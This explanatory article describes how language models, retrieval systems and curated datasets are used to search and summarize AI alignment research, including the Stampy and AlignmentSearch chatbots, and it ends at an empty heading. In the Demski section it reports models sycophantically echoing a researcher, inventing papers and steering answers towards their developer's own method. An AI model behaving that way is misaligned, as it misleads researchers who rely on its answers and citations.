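# Language models as tools for navigating and summarizing alignment research

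## What problem are these tools meant to solve?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. For example, a team might measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, and then try to train a model not to do this. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy and deals with questions such as how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. The field is growing quickly, and researchers publish in many places. To keep up, they increasingly turn to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can search, summarize and explain this work.

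Much of the debate about alignment takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site for essays on reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a narrower sister site for technical posts. Papers mostly go to arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review or without it. AI companies publish some of their results only on their own websites, and many researchers keep personal blogs. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a project that collected and analysed the field's writing, attributes this spread to a wish to share ideas faster. Having so many outlets makes the field opaque to young researchers trying to enter it.

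Ordinary scholarly indexes cover alignment research badly because some of it appears in forum posts. Services like OpenAlex and Google Scholar depend heavily on bibliographic records, which contain a title, authors, an abstract, a reference list and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. A forum post has a title and an author (sometimes a pseudonymous one), but normally no DOI and no formal reference list, since it cites other work by linking to it. The best objection to a post may also be in a comment underneath, and indexes of papers do not list comments. They do include preprints and conference papers, so a reader who relies on an index tends to see the alignment research that looks like ordinary machine learning and less of the conceptual argument around it.

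### Research debt

Even if all the research were gathered in one place, readers would still face texts that are hard to understand. In *Research Debt*, an essay in the online journal Distill, Olah and Carter (2017) compare this problem to the technical debt that programmers build up when they write software in a hurry. Research debt is the extra work readers must do when researchers explain, organise or connect their ideas poorly. Olah and Carter think the problem goes deeper than bad writing. Often nobody has thought an idea through properly, or somebody has but never published the better version, because such work rarely counts as a contribution.

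The essay's argument rests on simple arithmetic. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N people all want to follow one another's work, and each spends a hours explaining their own ideas and about b hours understanding each colleague's, then each person's total is roughly a + bN hours. Suppose a write-up takes 10 hours and reading one takes an hour. In a group of 11, each person spends 10 hours writing and 10 reading. If everyone doubled their writing time and thereby halved the reading time, each person's total would rise from 20 hours to 25. In a group of 101, the same change would cut it from 110 hours to 70. Careful explanation saves more time as a field grows, yet Olah and Carter find that few researchers think it worth diverting energy from new results. When there is too much to read, people specialise to cope, and the field fragments.

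Their remedy is distillation, which means reworking research into a clearer explanation that others can reuse. LessWrong's own page on the subject, *Distillation and Pedagogy*, has a looser definition: taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. By that standard almost any readable summary qualifies. Olah and Carter set the bar higher. A good explanation, they argue, often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled outsiders. (Machine learning researchers also use "distillation" for training one model on the outputs of another, which is an unrelated meaning.)

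### Four jobs, one question

A researcher facing this backlog may want a language model to find relevant work, summarize one work, synthesize many, or explain an idea to a particular reader. A tool can do one of these tasks well and another badly. For example, a graduate student in philosophy who is new to the field might want to know whether AI systems can do alignment research themselves.

Her first problem is that researchers discuss her question under names such as "automated alignment researchers" and "scalable oversight", which a newcomer is unlikely to search for. Without her knowing these terms, a good search tool would find the experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, as well as the posts and papers that dispute whether anyone should delegate such work at all.

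Next she wants a summary of that one paper. Chen and colleagues had AI agents, programs in which a language model takes many steps on its own, invent training methods to address ten failings of small language models, including sycophancy and deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied rival ideas for seven of the ten, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. A faithful summary has to include the caveats as well as the ranking. The humans could not revise their ideas after a trial, while the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours, so Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

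Synthesis starts when she compares this result with other work. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (also 2026), who argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors through. The experiment is compatible with that argument because it used fixed benchmarks to decide whether a method worked. So the answer to her question is roughly yes where a test already measures the failure, and much less certain where people have to judge the work. Chen and colleagues draw this connection themselves, but very often no text does, and the tool has to work out whether two documents disagree or merely concern different things.

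A large part of these tools' appeal is that they can handle many papers. Google DeepMind (2024) described an early demonstration in which its Gemini model picked out the most relevant of 200,000 papers and extracted specific data from them within a day. Extracting data, even on that scale, is easier than reconciling arguments.

Explanation depends on who is reading. Say the student gets stuck on the scoring rule in the experiment. For each test, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

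(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then combine the shares with a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the root. That explanation is enough for a statistician, but a philosopher may need an example. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a method cannot win by neglecting one of the tests. The statistician might instead need an explanation of "jailbreak", the field's word for a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

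Errors in one job also cause errors in others. If the search misses a paper, the synthesis cannot include it, and if the summary drops a caveat, the explanation will omit it too.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

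A likely continuation is usually true when thousands of pages describe the subject correctly, but for an obscure forum post that hardly anyone has discussed, it can be false, and the model may state it in the same assured tone as a true one. References are especially prone to this error because their form is so regular. A model can easily generate a surname, a year and a plausible title for a work that does not exist, which is called a fabricated reference. It may also produce a misattributed citation, which names a real work but gives it the wrong authors or cites it for something it does not contain. Developers can train models to signal uncertainty more often, and the experiment above shows that they still need to, since one of the ten failings that Chen and colleagues tried to reduce was answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty.

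When a language model is given documents, it still predicts one token after another, but it predicts from text that includes the documents, so the names and figures in them become far more likely to appear in the answer. The answer can draw on a post that appeared after training ended, and the reader can check it against the documents. But nothing in this process confines the model to the supplied text. It can misread a passage, merge two passages, or fill a gap with something plausible. Chen and colleagues define hallucination as making claims that a provided source does not support, which is the error that remains when the model has the documents. Many other writers use the word for any confident falsehood.

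### Retrieval and research agents

A person or a program has to choose the documents a language model works from. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages relevant to a question and the model writes its answer from them. The software starts with a corpus, a collection of documents gathered for software to search or analyse. It splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The software then computes an embedding for the question, measures its distance from the others (commonly by the angle between them, treating each list as an arrow in space) and gives the model the question and the nearest passages.

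This is how the philosophy student's plain wording can lead to a post on scalable oversight even though the two share no technical terms. But embeddings capture topic much better than they capture truth or agreement. A claim and its rebuttal share a topic, so their embeddings tend to be close together, and software that passes on only the ten passages nearest the query may include one and leave out the other.

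With a single round of retrieval, a system also cannot base new searches on what it has found. A deep research agent is a language-model system that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a cited report. Because each round of reading shapes the next search, it can go from a paper to the work that the paper criticises, much as a person would, but this takes more time and computing. Alignment researchers already build similar systems into their experiments. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every run began with four "librarian" agents that compiled a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then read the survey, searched the web again before each new proposal, and wrote up every method with at least five references.

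### How widely scientists use them

Scientists have adopted AI tools quickly. Aiken (2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used them in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, though only 27% believed they had adequate training in them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports on a survey of 637 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and the average respondent estimated that it saved them just under seven hours a week. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented.

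Surveys of this kind do not measure how much of the use is reading. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) provide better evidence in *Science at the Frontier*, which analysed logs of more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the split as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. Reading is therefore the largest single use, although the category does not separate finding, summarizing and explaining.

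The study has limits. All three authors work in some capacity for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a report in the Chinese science press, adds that the participants were already interested in using AI. 许 also reports that only software sorted the messages, which protected privacy but ruled out checking by hand. About 45% of the participants who also answered a survey said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers, and that this made the tool less valuable to them.

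Use beyond such volunteers is harder to measure. Physics World cites an OpenAI figure of almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, up nearly 50% over a year, with literature synthesis among the uses. The figure counts messages regardless of who sent them.

These figures describe scientists in general, and alignment researchers may well differ, since many of them study language models. Chen and colleagues required their 28 human participants to come up with their own concept, but let them use an AI assistant to search for papers and write up the idea. This is a small sign of what alignment researchers now regard as normal.

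## Which collections of alignment writing can they search?

A retrieval system can only find documents in its corpus. Some general tools search very large collections, such as the 45 million papers in OpenScholar, a system for literature reviews, but a collection of papers leaves out forum posts about alignment. Several people have built collections of alignment writing to fill this gap, and each had to choose what to include.

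### The Alignment Research Dataset

Later projects often use the same collection, the Alignment Research Dataset. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau, McDonnell and Reynolds built it in 2022 during AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people work together on safety research, and analysed it in *Researching Alignment Research*. It contains Alignment Forum posts, arXiv papers, transcripts of recordings and other texts. For the papers, they started with an existing bibliography from early 2020 and added more by hand, selecting strictly to minimise irrelevant papers.

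When Kirchner and colleagues counted papers by year, alignment papers on arXiv seemed to be declining, even though posts on the Alignment Forum were increasing. They suspected that their strict collection method had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to look for it.

The classifier uses only a paper's title and abstract. SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, turns these into an embedding x, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, converts the embedding into a score between 0 and 1:

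score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that hand-picked alignment papers tend to score high and the papers they cite tend to score low. The cited papers are hard to distinguish from alignment papers because they often deal with neighbouring subjects. Kirchner and colleagues then scored papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category and, after skimming some of the results, added those that scored above 75%. With these 4,621 papers included, the apparent decline turned into rapid growth.

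It is uncertain how many of the 4,621 papers belong in the collection. The classifier's AUC was 0.75 (the match with the cutoff is a coincidence), which means it would score a random alignment paper higher than a random merely cited paper about three times in four. A classifier with that accuracy can easily admit more irrelevant papers than relevant ones if most candidates are irrelevant. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 of 50,000 candidates concerned alignment, and the cutoff admitted half of these but only 5% of the rest, the collection would gain 1,000 alignment papers and 2,400 others.

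Users who distrust the classifier can keep only the papers that a person labelled as alignment research. According to *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the guide to version 1.0, each arXiv record has a field showing whether a person labelled it this way, along with the classifier's score and a citation level. The citation level is 0 for a curated paper, 1 for a paper that a curated one cites, and 2 for a paper one step further out.

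Kirchner and colleagues also looked for natural groups in the field. They used k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points, and settled on five because further clusters would have made the groups only slightly tighter. After skimming the articles, they named the clusters:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, about basic concepts and formal theory
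- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, with language models as the main example in 2022
- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning human preferences and keeping systems from acting against them

The alignment foundations cluster is the important one for anyone building a search tool. It contained most of the field's seminal work and appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, so an index of papers alone would miss most of the cluster. It also had little connection to the applied research on agents and tools. But some of that separation came from gaps in the collection. When Kirchner and colleagues added the papers that the classifier had found, some fell between foundations and agent alignment.

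The clusters deserve some caution, because k-means divides any data into however many groups the user specifies, in this case five, and the articles formed a continuum. Two years later, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) still used the five clusters to organise its account of the field's approaches, with interpretability and scalable oversight under tool alignment.

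### The Stampy rebuild

Volunteers from Stampy, the project behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, later took over the dataset. One of them recalls in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) that several of the project's software engineers had decided to work on AI safety full-time, and that their new group set out to make the dataset searchable. The volunteers revised its contents, prioritizing quality over quantity, and question-answering assistants now use the revised dataset.

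Their own description, also called *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, gives a total of 14,271 documents. Besides papers and forum posts, the sources include whole blogs, the research pages of OpenAI and DeepMind, the journal Distill, the wiki Arbital, course readings and YouTube channels. By file size, which is a rough measure, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement) make up 38% of the approximately 440 megabytes listed for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, and arXiv papers make up 27%. A tool that uses this collection will therefore be searching a good deal of informal argument. The volunteers warn that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk, and ask people who train models on the data to beware of this.

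The volunteers describe the LessWrong and EA Forum material only as "selected posts" and have not published their selection criteria. Each record has fields for votes and karma, a score based on readers' votes, so users can filter posts by their own threshold.

Filtering by votes is easy and removes much of what nobody found worth reading. But votes measure how a particular readership reacted at a particular time. A threshold of 30 points would keep an entertaining essay that 100 people liked and exclude a correct technical rebuttal that only six people read. Rebuttals often have fewer readers than the claims they answer, so a high threshold can remove disagreement that a reader needs to know about. Old posts may also score lower because fewer people were there to vote.

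The larger weakness of the public copy is its age. It was last updated on 16 November 2023, according to Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, and the files for blogs and videos are about three months older. This makes it nearly useless for the philosophy student's question, because the experiment by Chen and colleagues dates from August 2026. The code that gathers the documents is a better starting point, but as of 2026 it also needed work, and it did not collect comments.

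### A database that Claude read

Corm's *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a newer database, intended mainly for language models to read. Corm had no easy way to find, say, every paper that used a certain technique or released a useful dataset, so the database holds a summary and tags for each paper, written by Anthropic's Claude. An AI system with a specific problem can scan these short records and decide which papers to read in full.

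The papers passed through a funnel:

1. Corm asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of them. This produced about 350 starting papers.
2. Corm collected every paper that cited at least three of the 350, which came to about 8,000.
3. Claude picked out those it was confident were about AI safety, about 3,000, and read them.

The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. About 3,350 of them come from the first and third stages, and readers can submit missing papers. Corm switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save money after seeing how many papers there were, so Sonnet did about 70% of the reading and Opus did the rest. Claude also scored each paper for novelty and applicability, but Corm advises against relying heavily on those scores.

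To see how the second stage works, suppose three researchers each find a serious flaw in a popular method for supervising AI systems. The first publishes a paper that cites five of the 350 starting papers, so it reaches Claude, which judges it relevant and reads it. The second writes an equally good paper but cites only two of the starting papers, so it doesn't reach Claude. The third writes a forum post that links to two other posts and a book on the philosophy of science. It doesn't reach Claude either, because it cites none of the starting papers.

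| Work | Starting papers cited | Reaches Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 5 | Yes |
| Second paper | 2 | No |
| Forum post | 0 | No |

Claude never considers the post, so its quality makes no difference. The rule counts only the references that a work makes, so the post's count would still be zero even if 50 papers in the database later cited it. Repeating the search with the 3,000 papers as a new starting set would probably bring in the second paper, but a post that links only to other posts and a book would stay outside however often Corm repeated it.

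Corm acknowledges that the method favours work close to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and other work not on arXiv. The database also has little from 2020 and 2021, probably in part because of the citation rule, since earlier papers had fewer of the 350 available to cite. When Corm announced the database, it also had nothing from Distill, which published Olah and Carter's essay.

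The missing posts matter more in alignment than they would in most sciences. *Unintentional AI safety research*, an essay on LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. That share may have changed since. Corm has begun to add forum posts and blogs, building on the Stampy code.

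### Reviews that used models to sort the field

People who write surveys of alignment research face the same choices, and some have described how well software handled them. The most informative example is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series that groups papers and posts by research agenda. Its writers call it shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. The review has grown from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800.

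According to the review's *Methodology*, the team collected about 3,300 candidate links. They took all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. A language model then removed irrelevant links and assigned the rest to agendas. The team found that the model systematically left out relevant work, so they switched to a more cautious filter, went through everything that remained by hand and reclassified it. They also asked a model to revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried automated clustering, but neither worked well. This is an experienced team's judgement, and they did not measure how much the model missed. It is still relevant to Corm's database, where Claude sorted thousands of papers.

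*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) also combined software with human judgment. It reviews research on sociotechnical alignment, which concerns the social values and behaviour that language models should follow, and started from a keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Researchers use words such as "alignment" in several senses, so software grouped the papers by topic, which let the reviewers discard whole clusters that were clearly about something else, such as medical text or code generation. That left 790 papers, of which they kept 281. People labelled what each remaining paper was trying to align models with.

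Chen and colleagues went further and delegated the whole step to their librarian agents, which write a new survey for each run. The survey is therefore always recent, but a gap in it affects every research agent unless the agents fill it through their own later searches.

### How the collections compare

Unlike these reviews, *lesswrong 260509* is not filtered by subject or quality. It is a copy of LessWrong from May 2026 with 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. It includes every public post visible without logging in, except the short notes that the site calls shortform. Much of it has nothing to do with alignment (one post is about willpower and self-empathy), and 1,904 of the posts have a negative score. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the dataset's description.

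| Collection | Coverage | Newest material | Comments | How documents get in | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (Stampy) | 14,271 papers, posts, blog articles, videos and other texts | November 2023 | Number only | Chosen sources, with unexplained selection of some forum posts | MIT |
| Corm | Nearly 4,000 papers since 2020 | 2026 | None | Citations, then Claude's judgement | Not stated |
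| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | About 800 links on technical safety | November 2025 | None | Model filter, then people | Not stated |
| *lesswrong 260509* | 45,933 LessWrong posts on all subjects | May 2026 | 906,338 | No quality filter | Unknown |

The licence matters to anyone building a public tool. The MIT licence lets people copy and adapt material freely as long as they keep the licence notice. But the Stampy volunteers did not write most of the texts they collected, and they probably cannot grant rights that belong to the authors. The description of *lesswrong 260509* avoids this problem by listing the licence as unknown and granting no rights in the posts.

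### Comments, corrections and retractions

Most of these collections include posts but not their comments. Based on the averages in *lesswrong 260509*, LessWrong has about 61 million words of posts and about 96 million words of comments, so a collection of posts alone would omit roughly 60% of the writing. These figures cover the whole site, and the share for alignment posts may differ. The median post has four comments and about a quarter of posts have none, but the longest thread has 2,001. The most discussed posts therefore lose the most text, and these are likely to include the most disputed ones.

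According to the title of Corm's announcement, for example, the database includes every AI safety paper since 2020. A footnote notes that some are surely missing, but it took readers in the comments to establish that Distill was absent. A tool with access only to the post could report that the database had gaps but couldn't identify them.

Comments also show how researchers change their minds. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that comments could help teach an AI system to judge and revise its own ideas, a process that finished documents rarely show. Criticism is hard to find by other means. The Shallow Review used links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers and manual searches to look for critiques, but still describes its coverage of technical critiques as probably severely lacking.

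LessWrong users can retract a comment and leave its text in place, and 10,239 comments in the May 2026 copy, 1.1% of the total, are marked as retracted. A tool that copies the text without the mark will present withdrawn claims as ones their authors still hold. Corrections to posts are harder to catch because the author may just edit the text. A collection keeps the version from the day it was copied, so the public Stampy copy lacks any corrections made since 2023.

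Adding comments to a collection creates its own problems. The median comment on LessWrong is 60 words long, and many comments make sense only as replies. If software retrieves "No, this fails for the reason given above" on its own, the model can't determine what fails or why. A useful collection has to record which comment answers which, as *lesswrong 260509* does, and the search tool has to fetch the parent along with the reply.

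### Small and curated, or large?

A small collection suits retrieval because a language model sees only a few passages at a time. If ten passages fit and eight come from weak papers that repeat one another, the important one may be left out. After building the database, Corm concluded that most of its papers were not substantive. People can also check a few hundred entries properly. The Shallow Review's team asked ten colleagues to read the draft, then sent it to 50 technical researchers for comments on their own areas.

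Curators leave out work they do not recognise. The Shallow Review's team try to include early and unclear work, but say that they mostly fail and end up with research that already fits into a paper. They also deliberately exclude policy, misuse and several other subjects, and warn readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence against it. Users of a search tool will not see that warning unless its designers include it, and they cannot tell whether a missing paper was rejected, overlooked or never written. Curation is also slow. At two hours an entry, 70 agendas take about 140 hours before editing, and the team expect the field to outgrow the manual approach.

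For search, a large collection that records votes, dates, comments and why each document was included is probably better. A user can filter it down to the 200 best-regarded posts, but can't find posts that were never saved. The short list is better for a newcomer who wants an overview. This is a judgement based on how the collections work, since none of these projects tested whether its choice of documents led to better answers. The only accuracy figure among them, the AUC from 2022, is for sorting papers and predates most of the research that people now want to find.

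## How do question-answering assistants for alignment work?

The first assistants built on these collections came out of a competition. In early 2023, ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot that could explain AI risk to newcomers (*Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, 2023). Many people were then hearing for the first time that AI might cause human extinction, and ArthurB saw them raise the same objections and propose the same easy solutions. The plan was to index LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Arbital and some papers, and have ChatGPT answer questions from the search results. ArthurB thought it would take about a weekend.

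Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, built AlignmentSearch in response. Volunteers from Stampy also entered a prototype. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a slide deck from that April, lists five demos in all. ArthurB gave the prize to another entrant, but AlignmentSearch had more lasting influence. The Stampy volunteers built on it for the chatbot they announced in late 2023, in AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*. They hoped to serve newcomers as well as researchers and engineers who wanted to catch up on a specific topic. People usually call the chatbot Stampy, after the project.

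### From documents to passages

Both assistants use retrieval-augmented generation and split their documents into fixed-size passages. In AlignmentSearch, a passage was about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words, so a 3,000-word post would become about 18 passages.

Cutting text into fixed-size passages is simple, but it can split an argument. Suppose one passage reports the main result of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the next gives the caveats. The software treats these as separate texts, so if only the first resembles the question closely enough, the language model receives the result without the caveats.

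A passage also loses its context. The McGill students partly addressed this by adding the author's name and the document's title to every passage. A user could then ask for Paul Christiano's view of interpretability research and get passages he had written, even if his name wasn't in the original text.

The next step was to compute an embedding for each passage. OpenAI had recently cut the price of its embeddings roughly 500-fold, and the students paid about $50 to process 1.2 gigabytes of text. This low price helps explain why several small teams could build such a tool within weeks.

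### Choosing the closest passages

To compare a question's embedding with the stored ones, the software usually computes their cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. The result is 1 when both lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

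In a real embedding, no single number has a clear meaning. To keep the arithmetic visible, imagine embeddings with just three numbers, which reflect how much a text concerns debate, supervision and experimental error. (Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI, in which two systems argue opposite sides and a person judges.) A user asks, "Does debate help people supervise AI systems?", and the question's embedding is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The database holds three invented passages:

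| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A popular 2021 post reports a trial in which debate helped people supervise AI | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| A 2022 post explains why people will struggle to supervise very capable AI | (0, 1, 0) | 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.80 |
| A 2024 correction finds a scoring error in the 2021 trial, and the benefit disappears without it | (1, 2, 2) | 11 / (5 × 3) = 0.73 |

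If the software gives the model only the two closest passages, it leaves out the correction. The correction is the most important of the three, but it ranks last because most of its text is about the scoring error, which the question does not mention. The model will probably answer that debate helps and link to the 2021 post. The link works and the post does make that claim, so a user who checks the citation will find nothing wrong.

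The formula doesn't include dates or votes, so the 2021 post does not rank higher because it is early or popular. But popularity can have an indirect effect. If 40 later posts repeat the claim in similar words, their passages may also score above 0.73 and crowd out the correction, even when the software forwards 20 passages. A minimum vote score can also remove a little-read correction before the search starts. AlignmentSearch dropped LessWrong posts with negative karma, and according to a comment on Abram Demski's *LLMs for alignment research* (2024), the Stampy chatbot also required forum posts to have a minimum karma.

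Developers could improve these assistants without using a better language model. The software could pass more passages to the model, store each passage's date and links to later criticism, and run a second search for objections to whatever the first one found.

### Writing the answer

The software then builds a prompt from the chosen passages, the question, and instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources. The language model uses this prompt to write the answer. Because the software records which document each passage came from, it can turn the model's citations into links. This makes it much harder for the model to cite a work that does not exist.

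A follow-up question such as "What do its critics think?" means little without the earlier conversation, so the prompt has to include some of it. This leaves less room for passages. AlignmentSearch kept the user's last four questions and only the latest answer.

AISafety.info offered answers at three levels of difficulty. All three used the same retrieved passages and differed only in the instructions given to the model. The easiest level gives simpler wording, but if the search misses a correction, the answer will omit it at every level.

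### Human-written answers

AISafety.info had a collection of questions and answers, which its contributors write and edit by hand, before it had a chatbot. In the chatbot's 2023 version, the language model always wrote the first reply, and the chatbot then suggested follow-up questions that people had already answered. A darker background marked the human-written answers. When a user pointed at a common jargon term, such as Goodhart's law, the chatbot also showed a one-sentence human-written definition.

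AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes a different order, in which the site gives a human-written answer if it has one and generates an answer only if it doesn't. This seems better because an editor can correct a human-written answer once for all later readers, while a generated answer helps one person and may come out differently next time. Some people in the 2023 competition thread went further, including one commenter who expected carefully curated information to be much more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot.

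Recognising when a question already has an answer is difficult. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an informal review of sessions from June to August 2024, describes a user who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" (the idea that very different goals can lead an AI system to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources). The site had a human-written answer to that question, but the user got a generated one. The reviewer suggested comparing questions by meaning, as the chatbot already did with passages.

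Human-written answers have faults too. In another session, the follow-up answer was a single line, and the reviewer suspected that something was missing. A fixed list of answers also can't cover every question. The developer of a rival chatbot, which was designed to persuade people that AI is dangerous, found Stampy good at returning human-written answers but poor at handling very unusual questions. One of Stampy's developers replied that it had since improved a lot on such questions, though its answers were too dense for the average person.

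### What users and builders reported

A reader who tried AlignmentSearch for a few minutes after its launch found that it struggled with basic questions. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned AI turning humans into paper clips, added that some people consider the problem too vague, and then moved on to the importance of technical safety research. The answer included citations but was still a poor explanation. The reader recommended removing posts with few votes and testing the system on a curated set of questions and answers. The students who built AlignmentSearch agreed that such errors were a problem. They saw fewer of them with the full dataset, which they had not yet put online, and planned to favour better sources.

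The Stampy team warned at launch that their chatbot could be wrong despite citing references. At the time it ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already behind the best available, and it had no button for marking a bad answer. One reader thought users could report bad answers in the chat itself, since the team kept logs. A developer replied that they logged everything but had no process for finding feedback in the logs. Users could also paste a question, the answer and its citations into a separate form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*.

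By the summer of 2024 the chatbot was running on Claude. A reviewer of the recorded sessions found that it sometimes got stuck and sometimes printed the authors' names twice in each reference. When asked what was behind the chatbot, Claude answered and then made up the user's next question. A more serious bug was in the software that summarized the conversation so far, which wrongly included the newest question in the summary. Replies then often began by referring to the sources provided when there were none. The reviewer attributed nearly all of the strange output to this bug and had worked out a fix.

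Other sessions went better. Users from São Paulo, Iowa and Cape Town asked serious questions, such as why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective. The reviewer considered all the responses satisfactory, although the user in Iowa had to rephrase several times. Most visitors were only casually interested, and many left quickly.

### Are the assistants still maintained?

AlignmentSearch is no longer a separate tool, since its makers now direct people to the Stampy chatbot. Stampy's own status is less clear. In an undated appeal, AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team warned that the project was about to end. It had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with minimal staff, but still intended to finish an improved chatbot. The team wanted $40,000, enough for three or four months, and had raised $395.

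AISafety.info was still publishing answers in February 2026. Alignment Research Feed, a website that lists new alignment writing with short summaries, includes its answer on representation theorems from 26 February. This doesn't show that anyone was updating the chatbot or its documents. One user had already complained that the chatbot seemed to lack information about some newer sites. On the EA Forum copy of AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*, another asked whether other tools had replaced it, and somebody pointed to an attempt with NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents the user supplies.

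### Demski's complaint

Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, wanted more from language models than introductory answers. In April 2024 he reported that when a model wrote faulty code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked, but when he discussed technical AI safety with one, he got garbage.

Demski found this puzzling because the two tasks seem alike. A programmer turns an informal description into code, and a mathematical philosopher turns one into axioms. He also worried that if models speed up work on making AI more capable but not work on making it safe, their spread makes the situation worse. He therefore argued that developers should treat usefulness to safety researchers as a safety measure in its own right.

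Some of his complaints apply directly to question-answering. The models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he wrote and repeated his points back to him. When he asked for papers on a niche topic, they usually invented plausible ones. Claude also kept proposing constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, as the solution to whatever problem he raised. A student who asked such a model to compare approaches to alignment might get an answer slanted towards the developer's own research.

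Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers and collecting much richer feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A researcher might highlight a bad sentence, choose or write a correction, and preview how the change would affect other answers. He imagined a more sophisticated Stampy, with experts shaping how the model conducts a research conversation as well as what it knows. He did not want full automation to be the goal, because a plan to use AI for alignment research still needs some idea of what that research should be.

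The essay is based on one person's experience, mostly with models older than Claude 3, and Demski acknowledged that he had run no systematic experiments. He also considered the less troubling explanation that models help beginners more than experts, and that he may have been a better safety researcher than programmer.

Several readers offered other explanations. One blamed the shortage of training data in a specialised field and thought that Stampy's retrieval partly solved this. Another said that much safety work is fairly ordinary machine learning or mathematics, where models were already useful. A third asked what prompts Demski used. Demski replied that he mostly typed pages of loose thoughts and skimmed the responses. The reader, who had never had success with long conversations, recommended asking one question and rephrasing it several times. The hardest objection to Demski's remedy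 was that a model that collaborates better might help everyone equally, and more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. Demski shared this concern, which is why he wanted the training aimed at safety research.

Jacques Thibodeau, who helped build the Alignment Research Dataset, was planning an assistant for researchers in the same year. He thought many of them used language models less than they wanted to because they didn't know how to write good prompts, or because the models lacked context about their projects and information about the latest techniques. His plans included answers drawn from several papers and a sidebar explaining jargon and prerequisites.

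### How far have later models overtaken this?

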